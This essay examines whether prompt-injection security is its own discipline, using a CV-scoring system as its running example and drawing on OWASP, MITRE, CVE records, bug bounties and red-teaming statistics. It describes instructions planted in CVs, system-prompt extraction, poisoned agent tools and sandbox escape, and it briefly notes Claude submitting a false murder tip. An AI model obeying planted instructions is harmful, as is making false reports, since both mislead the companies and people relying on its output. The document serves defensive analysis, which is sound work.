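A company that wants to protect its CV scorer can choose among detectors, retrained models, permission rules and checks on intent. These defences are hard to compare because researchers test them against different attackers on different tasks. An established branch of security makes such comparisons easier. Its members agree on definitions and on what an attacker can do, run tests that others can repeat, keep a public register of flaws, write standards and train newcomers. Since 2023, security bodies have begun all of this work for language models, with uneven results.

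### Definitions and attackers

The main security bodies define prompt injection differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines it as input from an ordinary user or a malicious person that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This includes accidents, such as a model that scores CVs following a stray remark in an honest one.

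MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue of weakness classes, treats prompt injection as a fault in a product. *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. MITRE adds that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a different class. CWE-1427 may therefore not cover indirect attacks, such as an instruction planted in a CV, although most research on agents concerns attacks of this kind.

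*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists harmonised terminology among the things the field still has to produce. This research agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts.

Researchers agree more about the attacker. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues consider standard, the attacker writes at least one piece of content that the agent reads, knows how the system and its defences work, and keeps revising the attack, but can't change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Published tests still give attackers very different resources. AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds, for example, while Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 tries. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that researchers haven't agreed on what an adaptive attack on a fixed rule should involve, which makes it hard to test systems such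 as CaMeL and FIDES fairly.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. AI researchers often mix the two. By this distinction, a planted CV is a security problem and the false murder tip that Claude submitted is a safety problem. This helps in choosing a method, because threat modelling starts from an adversary and would probably have missed the tip, which involved no attacker.

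### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known attempt to rank the risks. Its third edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings, and improper handling of output. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

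For the first time, OWASP compared its experts' votes with recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. If both were marked out of 10, a risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents would score 7.5 overall, ahead of a risk with 6 for votes and 10 for incidents, which would score 7.0.

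Prompt injection made the list only because of those weights, as it had too few incidents to qualify otherwise. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rare, or if databases filed them by their results, for example as leaked data. Companies that sell protection against injection, such as Palo Alto Networks, also contribute to the list, and experts may worry most about what they work on. Misinformation, with many incidents but few votes, finished seventh.

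The list is more useful for identifying risks to consider than for judging how often each one occurs. According to an unofficial summary of the 2025 edition, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, it describes risks and not controls, so a company can't derive a test plan from it. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by including tiered mitigations for at least some risks.

### The register of flaws

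Prompt injection has had its own class in MITRE's catalogue since November 2024. MITRE places it under command injection, the class in which special characters in an input change a command. It mainly recommends cleaning user input of misleading or dangerous characters, and rates this as highly effective. Such cleaning suits one of the catalogue's own examples, a program that should accept only the code numbers of two weaknesses, but it suits a CV badly because a planted instruction can consist of ordinary sentences.

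MITRE's separate catalogue linking weaknesses to defensive techniques lists no defence for the class *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

Individual flaws get a CVE number in the public catalogue of software flaws. In mid-November 2026 the page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 records in that class of flaw. By comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reports that MITRE compiled its 2025 ranking from 39,080 records across all software, with cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second.

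The count of 29 is certainly too low, because EchoLeak and another Copilot flaw are filed under other classes. Trackers also disagree on the number. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 17 records, none known to have been exploited in real attacks. One of the 17 is for a building-control program that can load the wrong file from its own computer, and the record's description doesn't mention a language model.

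Three records show how differently such flaws can look once they are in the register. The assessments come from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and GCVE holds the Theia record:

| Product | What an attacker could do | Classes listed | Public exploit | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMS, a monitoring product | Get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | Prompt injection | Yes | Partial |
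| DeepSeek-Reasonix, an agent | Feed it hostile text through a file it loads | Prompt injection; accepting untrusted data along with trusted data | Yes | Partial |
| Eclipse Theia, a programming environment | Replace the assistant's instructions when a user opens a malicious project | Prompt injection; including functions from an untrusted source | None known | Total |

Most records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Reasonix flaw scores 5.3, 6.3 or 7.5 depending on the CVSS version, so its severity is either medium or high. The score combines factors such as how an attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is and what the victim loses, but it has no field for how often the attack works. Version 4.0 has a field for special conditions that an attack depends on, but its only values are "none" and "present". An injection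 that works once in 100 tries could therefore get the same score as one that works every time.

The score is also assigned to a product, but the damage depends on what a company connects to that product. MITRE describes the consequences of prompt injection as entirely contextual. For example, a model that only writes text might produce a slur, while the same model connected to a code interpreter might run an attacker's program.

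### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors generally accept an injection report if someone else's data or account is at risk, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. GCVE has a record from GitLab, which hosts software projects, for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The record cites a report on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies, which often pay them.

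Companies are much less willing to pay for jailbreaks than for conventional software bugs. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly. Google's reward programme for AI products, which opened in October 2025, also excludes them, but it pays for attacks that make a product leak a user's data or act in the user's account without permission. Companies revise these rules often.

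The line is sensible for a bounty, which pays for findings that somebody can fix, but it is a less helpful guide to harm. An applicant who plants a request for a score of 97 doesn't steal data or exceed a permission, yet the company gets a false score, and no single fix would prevent the next one. The REMS record shows another way in which the register is broader than the bounties. VulnCheck, a security firm, assigned it a number, although a user who reads an assistant's hidden instructions may gain very little.

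### Standards and trained people

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, modelled on its older ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary networks. CWE, by contrast, classifies faults in products. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that researchers from the security company Zenity contributed new techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS's first update of 2026. By February, ATLAS held 84 techniques, including publishing a poisoned tool for agents to use and escaping from an agent's isolated environment to the computer that runs it.

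In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 13 principles covering design to disposal. Most of the principles, such as keeping an inventory of assets, controlling access and monitoring behaviour, would be familiar to any security manager. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but a company could meet most of it without learning how often its CV scorer follows instructions that applicants write into their CVs.

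The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025 that covers direct and indirect prompt injection. That August it proposed AI-specific versions of its general catalogue of security controls, and in April 2026 it released a concept note on managing AI risks in critical infrastructure. These documents fit AI into existing frameworks rather than creating a separate one. Singh and colleagues think the frameworks need extending, because threats to systems built on language models change faster than the frameworks allow for and need their own defences.

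OWASP publishes much more than its list. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing rules while an agent runs. It also announced that it had published a table connecting its guidance to other organisations' frameworks, which companies may need because there are so many.

People who can apply all this are harder to find. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting at which 12 people from six US government agencies discussed software supply chain security. The participants noted that data scientists build many AI systems and doubted whether those data scientists had any security training. OWASP's project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, a figure that measures interest rather than skill. MITRE now groups its AI weaknesses partly so that teachers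 and students know which to learn first. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated a shared library of tools and teaching materials the most cost-effective step.

### Red-teaming and penetration testing

A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports ways in. Suppose the tester finds that a recruiter's account can open the payroll. A single successful attempt proves the flaw exists. The developer adds the missing permission check, the tester repeats the request, and it fails every time.

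AI red-teaming borrows the idea, but it usually produces a success rate. A red team might find that 4 per cent of the instructions it plants in CVs succeed. When the developer retrains the model or rewrites the model's own instructions, the team has to measure again, because the old attack may now work half as often or only in different words. A new model makes all earlier results out of date. MITRE therefore advises running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever the model or its weights change.

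Running a test "several times" is not enough to detect a rare failure. A model that fails 45 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and these cover only the attacks the tester thought of.

Red-teaming also has a wider scope. The OWASP guide to it, as the unofficial index *OWASP GenAI Security* describes it, includes jailbreaks and the theft of models as well as indirect injection. Khlaaf complained in 2023 that AI developers had adopted red-teaming and bug bounties without the process around them in ordinary security. Khlaaf proposed first writing down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, since nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use. The advice suits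 deployed systems. The CV scorer has one job, a few tools and a known group of outsiders who can write to it, so a red team can test it far more thoroughly than the model underneath.

Shared tests do exist, such as AgentDojo and Gray Swan's injection contests. *Last Week in AI Security* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute and five AI companies sponsored another of these contests in early 2026, with $40,000 in prizes. But Gekker and colleagues' experts still ranked specifications for high-quality red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority, which suggests that buyers can't yet tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Some of the agenda's leading contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the recommendation could enlarge its market. RAND, the research institute that co-produced the agenda, had independent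 reviewers check for such bias. Regardless of any bias, the inconsistency between published tests supports the recommendation.

### The example of cryptography

Cryptography was once in a similar position. Designers argued informally that a scheme was secure, and people relied on it until somebody broke it. Formal definitions such as Goldwasser and Micali's changed this. A modern definition describes a game played by an adversary with stated powers, and a scheme is secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers then prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The proof assumes that the problem is hard, but the assumption is explicit.

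In 2026 researchers at Microsoft and three universities proposed a similar foundation for AI. They treat chatbots, classifiers and agents alike as an "AIOracle" with two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER turns a prompt and its context into a result. A set called ATK lists the attacker's powers, such as tampering with the training data, adding text to the context, or seeing the inside of the model. Every result then has to pass a test:

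φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ means that the result is helpful, φ₂ that it is harmless, and ∧ that both must hold. The system is complete if its results pass when nobody interferes, and secure if they still pass against an attacker with the powers in ATK. This definition combines confidentiality, integrity and availability in one game and requires anyone who claims that a system is secure to state the attacker's powers.

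The researchers also propose splitting an agent into two systems. A "creative" system writes a program for the task, with enough structure and documentation for someone to check it. A "boring" system then tries to prove that the program will obey written requirements, and the program runs only if the proof succeeds. For the CV scorer, the proof could show that the program sends email only to applicants.

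The researchers concede that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful, so φ stands for a judgement that nobody can compute, such as whether a CV deserves 61 or 97. Goldwasser and Micali's definition avoids this difficulty because it compares what an adversary can compute with and without the ciphertext, whatever the message means. AI security also lacks a hard problem to base proofs on, as cryptography has in factoring. Ball and colleagues based a theorem about language models on a cryptographic assumption, but they used it to prove that certain filters fail, not that any defence works.

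The lack of proofs doesn't settle whether semantic security is a discipline. Web security has very few proofs, and the security of real systems often rests on informal assumptions. The more useful lesson from cryptography is probably to state the attacker's powers before claiming success. Researchers could do this without a theory of correct answers.

### The case for a separate discipline

The best argument for treating semantic security as a separate field is that its flaws behave differently from software bugs. Whether an attack succeeds depends on what its text means to a particular model, and the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. Engineers used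 to bugs that are either present or absent need different methods to decide whether such a system is fit to use.

No patch eliminates prompt injection as a class of vulnerability. Version 2.53.0 of DeepSeek-Reasonix closed one route by which hostile text reached the model, but the model still reads other text, which may also be hostile. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can mostly avoid, but that the comparison had proved false. The NCSC reached the same conclusion by considering how models process tokens. *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security, which mostly advises on ordinary computer security, calls injection an inherent threat to generative AI.

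Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that reviewers can inspect and approve ordinary software because it is fixed, while an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs. He expects security for agents to look more like the work of engineers who keep large websites running by watching for failures and correcting them quickly. That approach works for failures a company can detect and undo, but it protects poorly against a leak of four hundred home addresses, which can't be reversed.

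These differences are real but not unique to semantic security. Some ordinary bugs depend on the timing of two operations, so attacks on them also succeed only on some attempts, although a programmer can remove the cause. Spam and fraud are closer comparisons because no patch has eliminated either, senders and fraudsters adapt to every filter, and companies manage both with error rates, limits and reviews.

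### The case that it is ordinary security

The participants in the government summit held that systems built on language models "are still software". Flaws in them can therefore have CVE numbers and weakness classes like any others, and anyone who analyses them only as AI will miss most of the problem. Hamer and colleagues note that nobody had said this at their earlier summits. This was the view of a few unnamed officials in one session of a meeting about supply chains, and participants in that session also described the risks of language models as poorly understood. But the view fits EchoLeak and the Agentforce leak well, since an ordinary repair to a link filter or a domain list would have stopped each attack.

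MITRE takes a similar position in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category it added in April 2026. MITRE suggests in the category's note that the distinction between control and data is not necessarily as deep as AI researchers suppose, because its catalogue classifies insecure behaviour, whether the cause is code, configuration or data. It adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses in the surrounding software. Yet MITRE hasn't quite decided where prompt injection belongs. Three of the four weaknesses it lists as specific to AI, including prompt injection, also appear in *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, its category for weaknesses that are common in products without AI.

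Narisetty and colleagues argue that prompt injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They compare it to older flaws such as SQL injection, which developers contained by changing the structure of programs rather than by recognising hostile input. They think the equivalent for language models is a fixed rule outside the model that determines which actions are allowed.

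Lawyers can also judge these systems by existing standards. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) compares the use of language models in building security systems with established good practice and duties under EU law, and finds that it often falls short of both. The remedies include adding other systems around the model and, in some situations, not using a model at all. Ludvigsen's low opinion of models' programming ability is out of date, but the argument that new technology has to meet existing obligations doesn't depend on it.

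The authorisation argument works for the phone numbers that a planted instruction would send to an outsider, but not for the score of 97, because storing that score violates no permission and only its content is wrong. Many of Gong and colleagues' near-target attacks have the same form. A company can only find out how often the scores are false by testing the model.

### Old flaws with a new way in

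Singh and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that language models amplify old web vulnerabilities, change them or make them possible again, and that a survey of the model alone misses this. One of their examples concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program uses to search documents by meaning. If a web service exposes more data than its page needs, which is an old fault, an eavesdropper may be able to collect the embeddings of users' searches. The new risk is that the eavesdropper may then be able to reconstruct personal details from them.

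This view fits the published cases better than either extreme, but the boundary is hard to draw even in their work. They count excessive agency among the risks that fall outside conventional web security, but they also match it to missing authorisation, one of the most conventional weaknesses. Their table assigns prompt injection to five classes, four of which are old.

Whether semantic security is a discipline matters mainly for deciding who should be responsible for the CV scorer. An ordinary security team would look for the missing check on the payroll, the email account that can write to anyone and the forgotten domain. Faults like these turned most of the known attacks into leaks. The team would probably not measure how often a planted sentence raises a score, because that takes thousands of trials and a judgement about what each CV deserves. Machine-learning specialists might measure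 this well but overlook expiring domain names. For now, the company would do best to keep the scorer with its security team and add someone who knows how to test models.
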